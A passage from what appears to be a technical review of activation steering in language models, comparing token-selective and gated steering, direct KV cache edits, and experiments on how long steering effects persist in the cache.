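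Zhu and Zhu limited their safety, sentiment and politeness answers to 512 tokens. They say continued steering may be necessary for longer answers and for tasks that need control at several stages.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that behaviours differ in this way. The researchers decided at random, separately for each token, whether to add the vector. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxic language. For fear and sadness, steering 70% of the tokens kept over 75% of the effect. The emotional effect was therefore closer to proportional to the share of tokens steered, as one would expect if each steered token contributes a little and the text already generated does little to sustain the emotion.

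Whatever share of tokens they steered, they used the strength that worked best for steering every token. When they retuned the strength for each share, the best value rose as the share fell, which agrees with the trade-off between strength and number of tokens. Steering more tokens also made the text more repetitive and less fluent. So a behaviour that needs steering throughout an answer may not need it at every token.

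The same study reports that scattered steering beat steering an opening block of 32 or 64 prompt tokens. At a setting of 50%, it increased fear on Llama about twice as much as the opening block did. This is not strong evidence against steering only the beginning, because the setting means different things for the two methods. At 50%, scattered steering applies to half of the tokens in every text, while opening-block steering applies to the whole block in half of the texts and to none of the rest. The unsteered texts would be enough to halve the average effect. A fair comparison would steer the opening block in every text and tune its strength separately.

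Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, gives a more direct argument for repeating the vector. Morise steered Llama 3.1 8B at one token and found that little of the effect carried over to the next step. But Morise measured the next step at layer 16, the layer where the vector was added. Steering there changes keys and values only in the layers above, so the next token's activation at layer 16 can change only if the model chooses a different word. The test would need to measure higher layers to show that the cache carries little of the effect.

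Steering repeatedly can do more harm than steering once if the vector is unreliable. *ChainSearch* (2026) used 512 arithmetic search problems to test vectors meant to make a model's reasoning correct. The vectors didn't reliably point towards correct reasoning. Steering before every calculation changed more answers than steering before only the first, but mainly by making more of them worse. Adding steering after the calculations and after the model backtracked produced the largest increases in worsened answers.

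## Can a method choose which tokens to steer as it goes?

Eshraghi and colleagues found that steering a random half of the tokens can reduce toxic language almost as much as steering all of them. A method that chooses which half to steer might do better. Written instructions give a clue about which tokens to choose, because when a model follows an instruction, its activations change a lot at some tokens of its answer and hardly at all at others. A constant steering vector changes the activations by the same amount at every token.

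### Where does a written instruction act?

To measure this, Heyman and Vandeputte had a model answer a question with an instruction in the prompt, such as to flatter the user. They then ran the finished answer through the model twice, once after the prompt with the instruction and once after the prompt without it, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first at every token. The answer is the same in both runs, so the difference comes from the instruction. A small difference doesn't necessarily mean that a token is unimportant, because the flattering words before it may already be enough to make the model continue flattering the user.

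In heat maps of individual answers from Llama 3.2 3B, the differences were larger at sentence boundaries and at branching points, where the answer could turn towards flattery or away from it. This pattern is consistent with a concurrent method from Eshraghi and colleagues, which changes the model's output probabilities only where its next-token prediction is uncertain.

Heyman and Vandeputte also isolated each layer's contribution. Some layers added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question, while others acted on tokens throughout the text.

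### How can a small probe imitate an instruction?

Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt steering replacement (PSR) models replace the instruction with a vector whose strength varies from token to token. At each token, a small probe multiplies the activation h by a learned vector w, adds a learned number b and replaces any negative result with zero:

s(h) = max(0, h · w + b)

The model then continues with

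h + α s(h) v

where v is the steering vector and α is an overall strength that the user sets. Suppose h · w + b is 1.8 at a full stop and −0.4 in the middle of a phrase. With α at 2, the full stop gets the vector at strength 3.6 and the other token gets nothing.

This design assumes that an instruction moves activations along a single direction, and that how far it moves a token's activation can be estimated from that activation alone. The second assumption is plausible because a token attends to an instruction by comparing its query with the instruction's keys, and the probe similarly compares the token's activation with w.

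The one-layer version has a single probe and vector, while the all-layer version has a probe and vector in every layer, and each probe reads activations already steered in the layers below. Both versions learn from answers in which the written instruction worked.

There are two training objectives. Activation matching trains the steered activations to match those from the run with the instruction as closely as possible. In the one-layer version, it compares activations at the steered layer and every layer above it. The likelihood objective only makes the instructed answer more probable when the instruction is missing, so the activations can differ from those in the run with the instruction. In most experiments, a penalty discourages the probe from giving every token zero strength.

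### Does uneven steering work better?

The first test used vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as those from a written instruction, then compared how strongly the answers showed the trait, on a scale of 0 to 100. All the trained vectors in this table used activation matching:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
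|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, constant, difference in means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, constant, trained | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, PSR | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, constant, trained | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength at one layer raised the score by 9 to 25 points. Steering all layers with a constant strength raised it by 35 to 41 points, and varying the strength across all layers made little further difference. Steering the question along with the answer also made little difference.

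A constant vector may work well in all layers because the model makes its effect vary across tokens. A vector applied only at layer 16 changed every token equally at that layer, but by layer 26 the pattern of changes had started to resemble the pattern a written instruction produces.

The second benchmark, IFEval, checks whether answers follow instructions about format, such as avoiding commas or using only lowercase letters. The table shows the percentage of answers that did so, with the likelihood objective:

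| Method | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering or instruction | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| One layer, constant | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| One layer, PSR | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| All layers, constant | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| All layers, PSR | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Written instruction | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

The gap between constant and uneven steering at one layer is large, but the choice of tokens may not explain all of it. Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the steering strength α at 1 on this benchmark, and Bao and colleagues found that constant vectors trained at that fixed strength barely work. A probe can avoid this problem by learning to output large numbers.

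Written instructions still did best on Phi-3 and, by a wide margin, on Gemma 2 9B. Some instructions contain details that a single vector can't express, such as how many sections to write. When those were excluded, the all-layer PSR model beat prompting on three of the four models. Combining the one-layer PSR model with the written instruction raised accuracy to between 83% and 93%, although the answers became less coherent on most models.

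On AxBench, the all-layer PSR model with activation matching scored 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. The PSR model scored higher because it included the concept more successfully, but on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the question.

With activation matching at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the PSR model scored 0.900 and a constant vector scored 0.903. Bao and colleagues reached 0.905 on Gemma 2 9B by steering only four prompt tokens. Both papers report a score of 1.075 for prompting, so they probably used the same concepts. Three very different choices of tokens therefore gave almost the same score, and steering more layers improved it much more than changing the choice of tokens did.

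### Can a gate steer only when unwanted content appears?

A PSR model learns where an instruction would add a behaviour. To suppress a behaviour, a method can instead look for signs of it and steer only there. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, do this with a gate in each layer. The gate estimates the probability, g(h), that an activation comes from unwanted text. For an ordinary steering vector, the update is

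h + g(h) α v

A token that looks harmless gets almost nothing, and one that looks toxic gets nearly the full vector.

The researchers trained the gates on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. Nobody had labelled the individual tokens, so they averaged the activations over each sentence, reduced each average to five numbers and fitted a logistic regression. During generation, they applied the regression to single tokens.

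They tested the gates on prompts designed to elicit toxic answers. For each method, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by more than 3%. These are the results for contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues:

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B: toxicity / MMLU | Gemma 2 2B: toxicity / MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B: toxicity / MMLU |
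|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% / 60.8% | 18.5% / 53.1% | 29.4% / 74.2% |
| Constant vector | 13.7% / 60.0% | 4.5% / 51.8% | 14.2% / 73.1% |
| Gated vector | 8.6% / 59.8% | 3.5% / 51.8% | 9.8% / 73.0% |

The gate allowed stronger steering for about the same loss of accuracy. On Gemma 2 2B, it also improved the trade-off between toxicity and scores on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and coding. Decoding was 2% to 6% slower than with a constant vector.

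In a harmless version of the test, the researchers steered a model away from bananas. Given the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, the model with the constant vector wrote about creating a "User" class in a computer program. The gate left this text alone, so the gated model continued the fairy tale, even at twice the strength. But the gate doesn't improve the text it does steer. When the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, the gated model stopped mentioning bananas and wrote that the monkey "lives in the file 1.txt".

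The gate is also only moderately good at finding the right tokens. On 2,000 posts in which people had marked the toxic passages, it ranked a toxic token above a harmless one from the same post 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Can a gate choose dimensions as well as tokens?

Opening a gate still adds the whole vector, including entries that have little to do with toxicity. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two gates for each dimension of the activation.

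The first gate is fixed before generation and keeps a dimension only if its values differ reliably between toxic and harmless text. The second gate checks the dimension's current value at each token. It uses two bell curves, one fitted to values from toxic text and one to values from harmless text, and allows steering only if the current value is more likely under the toxic curve. For example, if the curves are equally wide, with the toxic one centred on 2 and the harmless one on 0, the cut-off is 1, so a value of 1.4 is steered and a value of 0.3 is left unchanged.

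The full update is

h + α g(h) (m₁ ⊙ m₂(h)) ⊙ v

where m₁ and m₂ are lists of ones and zeros from the two gates, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

Fereidouni and colleagues tested this on toxicity and on removing seven concepts, such as footballs and clouds, from a model's answers. They used the same limits of 5% on perplexity and 3% on MMLU, but measured MMLU by the probability of the correct option. The concept scores below are percentages of the unsteered score:

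| Method | Toxicity: Gemma 3 4B / Qwen3 1.7B | Concept score: Gemma 3 4B / Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% / 6.42% | 100% / 100% |
| Token gate from *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* | 3.52% / 4.06% | 68.0% / 66.4% |
| Token gate and fixed dimension gate | 2.06% / 3.18% | 71.3% / 63.9% |
| Token gate and changing dimension gate | 1.26% / 1.86% | 56.2% / 60.4% |
| All three gates | 0.48% / 2.32% | 53.1% / 59.2% |

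The best toxicity result, 0.48%, is about 24 toxic answers out of 5,000, compared with 176 for the token gate alone. Fereidouni and colleagues tuned the first dimension gate on this same model and task, which could inflate the result. But toxicity stayed at or below 0.70% for every threshold they tried, so tuning explains little of the improvement. Most of the improvement came from the gate that checks current values. Removing concepts was harder, and more than half of the original score remained.

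### What does a mistaken gate cost?

A gate can also trigger on the wrong text. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, which checks a condition during the first pass over the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, CAST adds a refusal vector in every later pass, so one mistaken decision can spoil the whole answer.

*AlphaSteer* (2025) reports such a failure. CAST's condition misclassified maths problems as harmful requests, so the models refused them and scored 0% on two maths benchmarks. In the toxicity tests by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, CAST left Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU accuracy unchanged, so an unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that a gate won't trigger steering on other harmless text.

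Later papers don't always use CAST in its original form. Fereidouni and colleagues describe it as a gate that checks the current activation at each step. That version can close again during an answer, so we can't use its results to judge how well the original prompt-level gate works.

A gate's choice of tokens should also beat a random choice. Eshraghi and colleagues propose random steering as a control for every selective method, because steering fewer tokens can by itself reduce the damage to fluency. The main comparisons for PSR models and the two gated methods lack this control. Selective steering often beats constant steering in these comparisons, but we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from choosing the right tokens. A fair control would steer the same share of tokens, chosen at random, with the steering strength tuned separately.

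Like Scalena and colleagues' dynamic schedule, the method in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* uses the model's predictions instead of a trained gate. It rejects steered predictions that are implausible under the unsteered model.

### What does a closed gate leave in the cache?

When a method skips a token, steering applied to earlier tokens still affects that token, because it attends to their cached keys and values.

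The calculation for a single attention head extends easily to gates. If the attention weights stay fixed, the head's output at a skipped token moves by

α W_V v · Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gate's value at earlier token i and wᵢ is the attention that token receives. Suppose three earlier tokens had gate values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and now receive 20%, 30% and 10% of the attention. The sum is 0.18 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.26. If no other token was steered, the skipped token still gets 26% of the shift that full steering of every token would produce in that head. This leftover could matter a lot for refusal, since Cheng and colleagues found that refusal steering works mainly through values.

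A gate that reads and steers the residual stream at a single layer can't detect the leftover effect, because the altered keys and values are all in higher layers. The one-layer PSR model and the gates in *GAPS* have this limitation. Their output for a token may be the same as if nothing had been steered, even though the layers above still use the altered keys and values.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues place gates on the output of attention in every layer, where the altered values arrive, so gates in higher layers can respond to earlier steering. They note that a gate steers less when lower layers have already moved an activation away from toxicity. If the same happens from one token to the next, a gate might close because values cached from earlier steered tokens are still moving the activation away from toxicity.

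None of these three papers measures how much steering remains after a gate closes. The tests on Wikipedia text and exam questions mostly show what happens when the text contains little that would open a gate. A better test would put a harmless question after a toxic passage, so that the gate opens and then closes.

Heyman and Vandeputte come closest, because they compare activations with and without steering on the same text, in the steered layer and in later ones. If a token is steered with zero strength at layer 16 but its activation differs at layer 26, the change must have come through attention to steered tokens. But their analysis averages over all tokens and doesn't separate out the skipped ones.

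A separate experiment confirms that stored states can affect unsteered tokens. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed a fixed first turn of a conversation. They then removed the steering vector, kept the cache and asked the model whether someone had injected a concept. The text was the same with and without steering, so any difference in the answers had to come from the cache. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, steering raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without the document, the probability rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. An effect can therefore remain in the cache without showing in the answer to a simple question. This experiment steered the whole first turn, so a gate that applies steering to only a few tokens might leave a much smaller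 effect in the cache.

How much of the steering's effect remains after the gate closes also depends on whether the code uses a cache. Fereidouni and colleagues apply their update to the last token of the text so far, but don't say whether they generate with a cache. Without one, the only remaining effect would be the words already chosen under steering. To get the same result with a cache, a method could keep a second, unsteered cache of the same text and switch to it whenever the gate closes. That would double the memory used for caching and require an extra pass for every steered token.

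## Can the cache be edited directly instead?

The methods so far change the cache only indirectly, by changing the activations. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues edit the cache directly, once, at a single token. They use this method, which they call cache steering, mainly to make small models reason step by step before answering.

### How cache steering works

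The steering vectors come from pairs of long prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same few solved questions, followed by the same new question. In one prompt, the solved questions include reasoning steps written by GPT-4o. In the other, they have only the answers. Belitsky and colleagues run both prompts and record the keys and values at the last token in every layer. They then average the differences over N pairs, which gives two vectors per layer:

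S_K = (1/N) Σ (key with reasoning − key without)

S_V = (1/N) Σ (value with reasoning − value without)

To steer a new question, they run the prompt normally and then change the cached key K and value V of one token in every layer:

K becomes K + c_K S_K

V becomes V + c_V S_V

The numbers c_K and c_V are separate strengths for keys and values. The model then generates its answer from the edited cache, with no steering code running.

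Belitsky and colleagues usually edit the cache entry for the last token of the chat template. By the end of prefill, the model has already used that token to choose the first word of its answer, so the edit alone would come too late to affect that word, which can determine whether the model reasons or answers at once. They therefore append a neutral token, such as a newline. The model processes this token after the edit and attends to the edited entry, so the edit can affect the first word.

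Editing an earlier token would also avoid the problem, but for most datasets the edit worked best at the token the vectors came from. An extra newline can change an answer by itself, so a fair baseline should include the newline too.

### Does it make models reason better?

Belitsky and colleagues tested six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks: science questions (ARC-Challenge), grade-school maths (GSM8K), general common sense (CommonsenseQA) and physical common sense (PIQA). The table gives average accuracy over the six models when they always pick the most likely token. Activation steering here means adding a difference-in-means vector to the activation of every new token at one layer.

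| Method | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.9% | 49.1% | 55.8% | 65.9% |
| "Let's think step by step" in the prompt | 61.1% | 50.9% | 56.3% | 68.2% |
| Activation steering | 60.6% | 49.6% | 55.2% | 66.3% |
| Cache steering | 62.6% | 49.1% | 56.8% | 67.5% |
| Cache steering and the prompt | 62.0% | 51.5% | 56.5% | 69.1% |

Cache steering beat activation steering in 19 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, but Belitsky and colleagues tuned cache steering more. They searched over strengths, the number of prompt pairs and the number of solved questions in each. For activation steering, they fixed the pairs and questions and tried three strengths at a few middle layers. Cache steering beat the written request to think step by step in 13 of 24 comparisons.

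Cache steering made almost no difference on GSM8K. Four models improved by less than a percentage point and two got worse, including Llama 3.2 3B, which fell from 68.5% to 67.2%. When the models sampled their answers instead of always picking the most likely token, five of the six did slightly worse with cache steering.

The effect on answer length was much clearer. On ARC-Challenge, the average answer from the smallest model grew from 22 tokens to 315, and Llama 3.1 8B's grew from 178 to 315. On GSM8K, Llama's answers grew only from 185 to 207. Belitsky and colleagues suggest that the models had already been trained on GSM8K and write out their reasoning without being asked, which would also explain why accuracy hardly changed.

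Longer reasoning can also lead a model away from the right answer. One multiple-choice question asked how the first windshield wiper helped people. Without steering, Llama 3.2 1B correctly answered that it made driving in bad weather safer. With steering, the model reasoned that drivers no longer had to keep stopping and starting, then answered that the wiper kept people from driving too fast.

The results on Llama 3.1 70B were more promising. Editing the cache raised accuracy from 66.2% to 73.6% on a set of harder maths problems, while the written request lowered it to 62.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, both methods raised accuracy from 40.4% to 45.0%. The test has only 198 questions, so the gain is nine correct answers.

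### How much time does it save?

Belitsky and colleagues measured about 10 milliseconds per token on an H100 GPU, both with cache steering and with no steering. Activation steering took about 15 milliseconds, and the gap was wider when the model answered 16 questions at once.

As in Xu and colleagues' tests, the delay probably comes from the steering software and not from the addition itself. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) reports a similar delay in a robot-control model. Steering added 31 milliseconds to a call that ran the hook ten times, or about 3 milliseconds per run, and simple vector addition took about as long as a more complicated method. (This is a different COAST from the one that Zhu and Zhu tested.)

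With other software, the delay can almost disappear. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) found negligible overhead from fixed vectors on two Gemma 2 models, and *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) found no measurable delay during decoding. Xu and colleagues reported a slowdown of 4% to 14%. Cache steering avoids the delay, but a 50% slowdown is not typical of activation steering.

The time per token also doesn't reflect the length of the answer. Cache steering lengthened Llama 3.1 8B's answers from 156 tokens to 297, averaged over the four benchmarks. At 10 milliseconds per token, an average answer would take 3.0 seconds instead of 1.6.

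### Does a single edit avoid build-up?

Belitsky and colleagues argue that activation steering is unstable because its effects accumulate across layers and decoding steps. They say cache steering eliminates this accumulation because it changes cache entries that the model no longer transforms.

This is true of the edited entries. Changing a token's value in layer 5 doesn't change its stored value in layer 6, and the method adds nothing more at later steps. But the tokens that attend to those entries still pass through every layer. When a new token attends to an edited entry in layer 1, its residual stream changes, and so do its query, key and value in layer 2. It then attends to another edited entry in layer 2, and so on through the remaining layers.

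A simplified calculation shows how the effect can grow. Suppose each layer has one attention head, which gives 10% of its attention to the edited token and 50% to tokens processed after the edit, including the current one. The edit raises the edited token's value by 1 in every layer. Attention weights stay fixed, a change in a token's stream changes that token's value by the same amount, and the model has no feed-forward networks or normalisation.

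| Layer | From the edited entry | From tokens processed after the edit | Total change in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.475 |

Without build-up, the total after three layers would be 0.30. The new tokens also store keys and values computed from their altered streams, so the effect reaches later tokens through those entries as well as through the original edit. Build-up can still happen when the cache is edited directly, although a real model's normalisation would limit it and the model's other components could strengthen or weaken it.

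An edit that is too strong can also ruin the text. When Belitsky and colleagues steered a small model towards answers that state a strategy and then carry it out, many answers repeated "Strategy:" in a loop. They think they may have oversteered the model, since they hadn't tuned the strength for each style.

Their main evidence for stability is a test on Llama 3.2 1B, in which accuracy on ARC-Challenge changed little as they varied the strengths. It peaked at 55.0% with a value strength of 6 and fell below 52% at strengths above 8. The same model scored 53.7% without steering in the main experiment, so accuracy may have been stable partly because the edit had little effect on it at any strength.

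### Why edit values and not keys?

In practice, cache steering mostly changes the cached values rather than the keys. The best settings found in the search had a key strength of zero for nearly every model and benchmark, with value strengths between 1 and 10. In the test on Llama 3.2 1B, a key strength of 0.3 gave the highest accuracy, 56.4%, but any strength from 0 to 0.4 gave similar results.

In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) found that larger changes to keys seriously damaged the output. Pustovit computed caches from 30 pairs of code examples, one written with care about errors and the other written sloppily, and added the difference between the caches to a new cache. Changing both keys and values at strength 1 left only 27% of the outputs coherent.

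Changing only the values worked much better. Pustovit scored answers to 15 coding tasks from 0 to 9 for defensive habits such as error handling, and counted an answer as coherent if its code was syntactically valid:

| Value strength | Qwen3 8B: score / coherent | Llama 3.1 8B: score / coherent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 / 100% | 1.47 / 100% |
| 1 | 1.13 / 100% | 2.00 / 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.60 / 100% | 2.47 / 100% |
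| 2 | 1.93 / 100% | 2.33 / 100% |
| 3 | 0.40 / 20% | 1.93 / 100% |
| 5 | 0.00 / 27% | 1.33 / 93% |
| Text in the prompt instead | 3.67 | 3.80 |

The edit's best result on both models was 43% of the improvement from text in the prompt. On Qwen, raising the strength from 2 to 3 took the model from its best score to mostly broken code, so value edits aren't always stable either.

Editing only the middle third of the layers gave the full effect on Qwen and 80% of the improvement on Llama. Editing the last third did almost nothing. These scores are noisy because they come from only 15 tasks. Another of Pustovit's experiments used the same strength on Qwen and scored 1.27 instead of 1.93.

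Pustovit also measured how steering Qwen towards a formal style affected its accuracy on 200 questions, which it answered from facts stored in the cache. Accuracy stayed at 72% to 73% up to a strength of 0.7, then fell to 67% at strength 1 and 40.5% at strength 2.

Pustovit blames the damage from key edits on positional rotation, which is applied to keys but not values. The cache stores keys after they have been rotated. *KVBoost* (2026) explains that software moving a cached key from position 50 to position 1,050 must first rotate it by another 1,000 positions.

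Rotation could also distort the key vectors in cache steering. A prompt with reasoning steps is longer than one without, so their final tokens are at different positions. A key's entries rotate at different speeds, the fastest by about 57 degrees per token. If the prompts differed in length by three tokens, the fastest entries would point in nearly opposite directions even if the keys were otherwise identical. Subtracting one key from the other would give a large vector unrelated to reasoning.

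Software can correct for the rotation by undoing it before subtracting the keys, then rotating the difference to the edited token's position. Pustovit didn't test whether this would make key edits work. Even with the right rotation, keys may be harder to edit, because raising one token's attention score by 3 multiplies its weight by about 20 before the softmax rescales the weights.

Scaling a key avoids the problem of rotation because it changes the key's length but not its direction. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, scaling an instruction's keys consistently worked better than scaling its values. So editing keys can be useful for drawing more attention to something already in the prompt. Editing values seems safer for adding a new behaviour. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), transferring altered values between caches reproduced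 about 54% of an earlier edit's effect, compared with 14% for keys.

### Does it work beyond reasoning and coding style?

A single edit to the cached values can have a very large effect when the prompt already contains an instruction for the desired behaviour. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models a system instruction that conflicted with the user's, for example to answer in English when the user asked for French. They looked for attention heads in which the user's instruction contributed more to the first predicted word than the system instruction did. In those heads, they scaled up the values for the system instruction and scaled down the values for the user's instruction.

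Across three Llama and Qwen models, the share of answers that followed the system instruction rose from 4–18% to 70–92%. Telling the models to always follow the system instruction raised the share to at most 32%. Scaling a token's value changes only that token's contribution to the head's output, whereas changing one attention weight also changes the other weights. Scaling values also works with fast attention software, while changing attention weights directly slowed generation by up to 2.4 times.

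Another option is to add new entries to the cache. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute keys and values from a short description, such as "extraverted", and let selected attention heads attend to them alongside the prompt. They store the keys before rotation, which avoids the problem of position. On personality tests, this method changed the intended trait with fewer side effects on other traits than contrastive activation addition did. It did better than a written prompt in two of four tests and worse in the other two.

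Cache steering scored 0.180 overall when Bao and colleagues tried it on the AxBench task of mentioning a chosen concept, compared with 0.919 for a trained full-sequence vector. They ran the official code on Qwen2.5-32B and made the cache-steering vectors from prompts with and without a request for the concept. They tested cache steering on 10 concepts and the trained vector on 100, but this difference hardly matters because full-sequence vectors scored about the same on the smaller set.

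Bao and colleagues used strengths of 0 for keys and 6 for values without tuning them, because Belitsky and colleagues had used these settings for many of their models and described the method as robust. But those models had at most 8 billion parameters, and their task was to reason, not to mention a concept. Bao and colleagues also report only the overall score, which would be low whether the edit was too weak to introduce the concept or so strong that it ruined the answers.

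The comparison is also between an untrained vector and a trained one. Untrained difference-in-means vectors did badly on the two Gemma models even with full-sequence steering, so much of the gap may come from training. Bao and colleagues' trained prompt-only vectors, which change the cache indirectly, did better on Qwen than the full-sequence vector. To measure how much is lost by editing the cache directly, one would have to train the value edits on the same examples and tune their strength.

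## How long does the effect last after steering stops, and what carries it?

A steered cache entry stays altered for as long as the application keeps the cache, but the change in behaviour may end sooner. If the effect continues after steering stops, it could depend on the altered keys and values, or only on the text generated during steering. Zhu and Zhu do not establish which explanation is right.

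### What does each explanation predict?

In a long answer, an effect carried by the cache should weaken as the altered entries receive a smaller share of the attention. An effect carried by the text can last much longer because the model keeps adding text that shows the same effect. For example, a model is even more likely to continue in Italian after ten Italian paragraphs than after one.

Changing the topic should also help show whether the text or the cache carries the effect. Suppose steering makes a model mention weddings in an answer about cakes, and the user then asks about tax returns. If the text carries the effect, the model should mostly stop mentioning weddings, because nothing in the cake answer suggests bringing them up when discussing tax. If the cache carries it, the model could mention them again. This test works less well for style, since a model may keep a formal tone whatever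 the subject.

The clearest test of what carries the effect uses a behaviour that the opening words don't reveal. Suppose a vector makes a model end its answers with a joke, but the first hundred words are the same with and without it. If steering stops after those words and the joke still appears, the cache must carry the effect, because the text is identical. Zhu and Zhu's tasks on the format of the final answer come close to this test, although the working before the answer may contain clues.

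The cache and the generated text can also carry the effect together. An altered cache may slightly change the odds of many words, and each word the model picks then becomes part of the text.

### How quickly should a cached effect fade?

If a head attends equally to every token, the share of its attention that falls on steered tokens is just their share of the context. Take a 20-token prompt:

| Tokens in the context | Four prompt tokens steered | Whole prompt steered | Every generated token steered | Full-sequence steering |
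|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 120 | 3.3% | 17% | 83% | 100% |
| 1,020 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 98% | 100% |

With fixed attention weights, the shift in the head's output is proportional to the share of attention on steered tokens. After 1,000 generated tokens, four steered prompt tokens have 1/51 of their original effect, so they would need 51 times the strength to keep the same effect. Steering the full sequence keeps the effect constant without increasing the strength.

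Real heads concentrate on particular tokens, so the effect can fade much more slowly or much faster than it would with equal attention. If a head always gives half of its attention to the first token of the text, and that token is steered, its share is still 50% at 1,020 tokens, about 500 times the equal share. If a head instead gives 99% of its attention to the latest 30 tokens and spreads the rest evenly, four steered prompt tokens get only 0.004% at that length, about a hundredth of their equal share. Bao and colleagues' results with 1,000-token prompts also differed widely between models.

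Attention can also pick out a single altered token. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt with ten labelled tokens, added a concept vector at one of them and asked which token had been altered. The text was the same every time. Depending on the model, 44% to 66% of answers were correct, compared with 10% by chance. These figures are for concepts that had worked well in an earlier screening.

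The models relied heavily on one or two heads in a single layer to select the position. These heads attended to the token just after the altered one, and that token had presumably picked up the change by attending to the altered token. When the researchers redirected the heads to a different position, that position became the models' most common answer.

This kind of relay is another reason an effect may fade more slowly than the table suggests. *KVEraser* (2026) also describes such a relay for passages in a prompt.

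A calculation with two layers gives an idea of the size. Suppose every head attends equally to all tokens, and any change in a token's stream passes on in full. In the lower layer, the token at position t receives 4/t of the full shift from the four steered tokens. In the higher layer, token 1,020 gets 0.4% from the steered tokens directly. It also attends to the 1,000 generated tokens, which have small shifts of their own, and these add

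(1/1,020) × (4/21 + 4/22 + … + 4/1,020) ≈ 1.5%

The relayed part is about four times as large as the direct part. Real layers may strengthen or cancel the relayed part, so only an experiment can show how much of it remains.

### An experiment that would separate the two

The experiment would swap the text and the cache independently. For start-only steering, it could work like this:

1. Generate the first 100 tokens of an answer with the vector at the last prompt token, and another 100 without it. Call these the steered text and the neutral text.
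2. Run the model over the prompt and each text twice, once with the vector at the last prompt token and once without. This gives four caches.
3. Let the model continue from each cache with no vector, and score only the new text.

| | Cache computed with the vector | Cache computed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Steered text | Both can carry the effect | Only the text can |
| Neutral text | Only the cache can | Neither can |

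Suppose the behaviour appears in 60% of continuations when both the text and the cache can carry it, 50% with only the text, 15% with only the cache and 10% with neither. The text alone would then add 40 points and the cache alone 5. Together they add 50, so the remaining 5 points would come from combining them.

Repeating this with texts of 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens would show how quickly each part fades. A further version could restore the original keys and values only at the steered token. Any cached effect that remained would have to be relayed through later tokens.

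Published experiments cover parts of this design, but none of them runs all four conditions after a brief period of steering.

### Keeping the text and changing the cache

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Reasoning models often stop to check their work, in paragraphs that begin "Wait" or "Hmm". Vitenko steered Qwen3 1.7B away from this by adding a vector, scaled to the same length as the activation, at every paragraph break. Vitenko then ran the model twice over 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens), once with the vector added at the same breaks and once without it.

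About 1% of the tokens came straight after a steered break, and the vector made the typical token in this group 793 times as probable. The vector could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and it hardly changed their probabilities. The median ratio of a token's probability with the vector to its probability without it was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2.

This is good evidence that the cached vectors had little effect on most words. It also fits the dilution argument, since equal attention would give the steered tokens only about 1% of the weight. But the test is weak on the words that matter most, because whether a paragraph begins with "Wait" is decided right after a paragraph break, where the vector affected the next word directly. Many of the remaining words in a calculation are probably near-certain with or without steering, and a word with a probability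 of 0.99 can't become 20% more likely. A better test would stop steering halfway through each answer and count how soon the "Wait" paragraphs return, with the steered cache and with a recomputed one.

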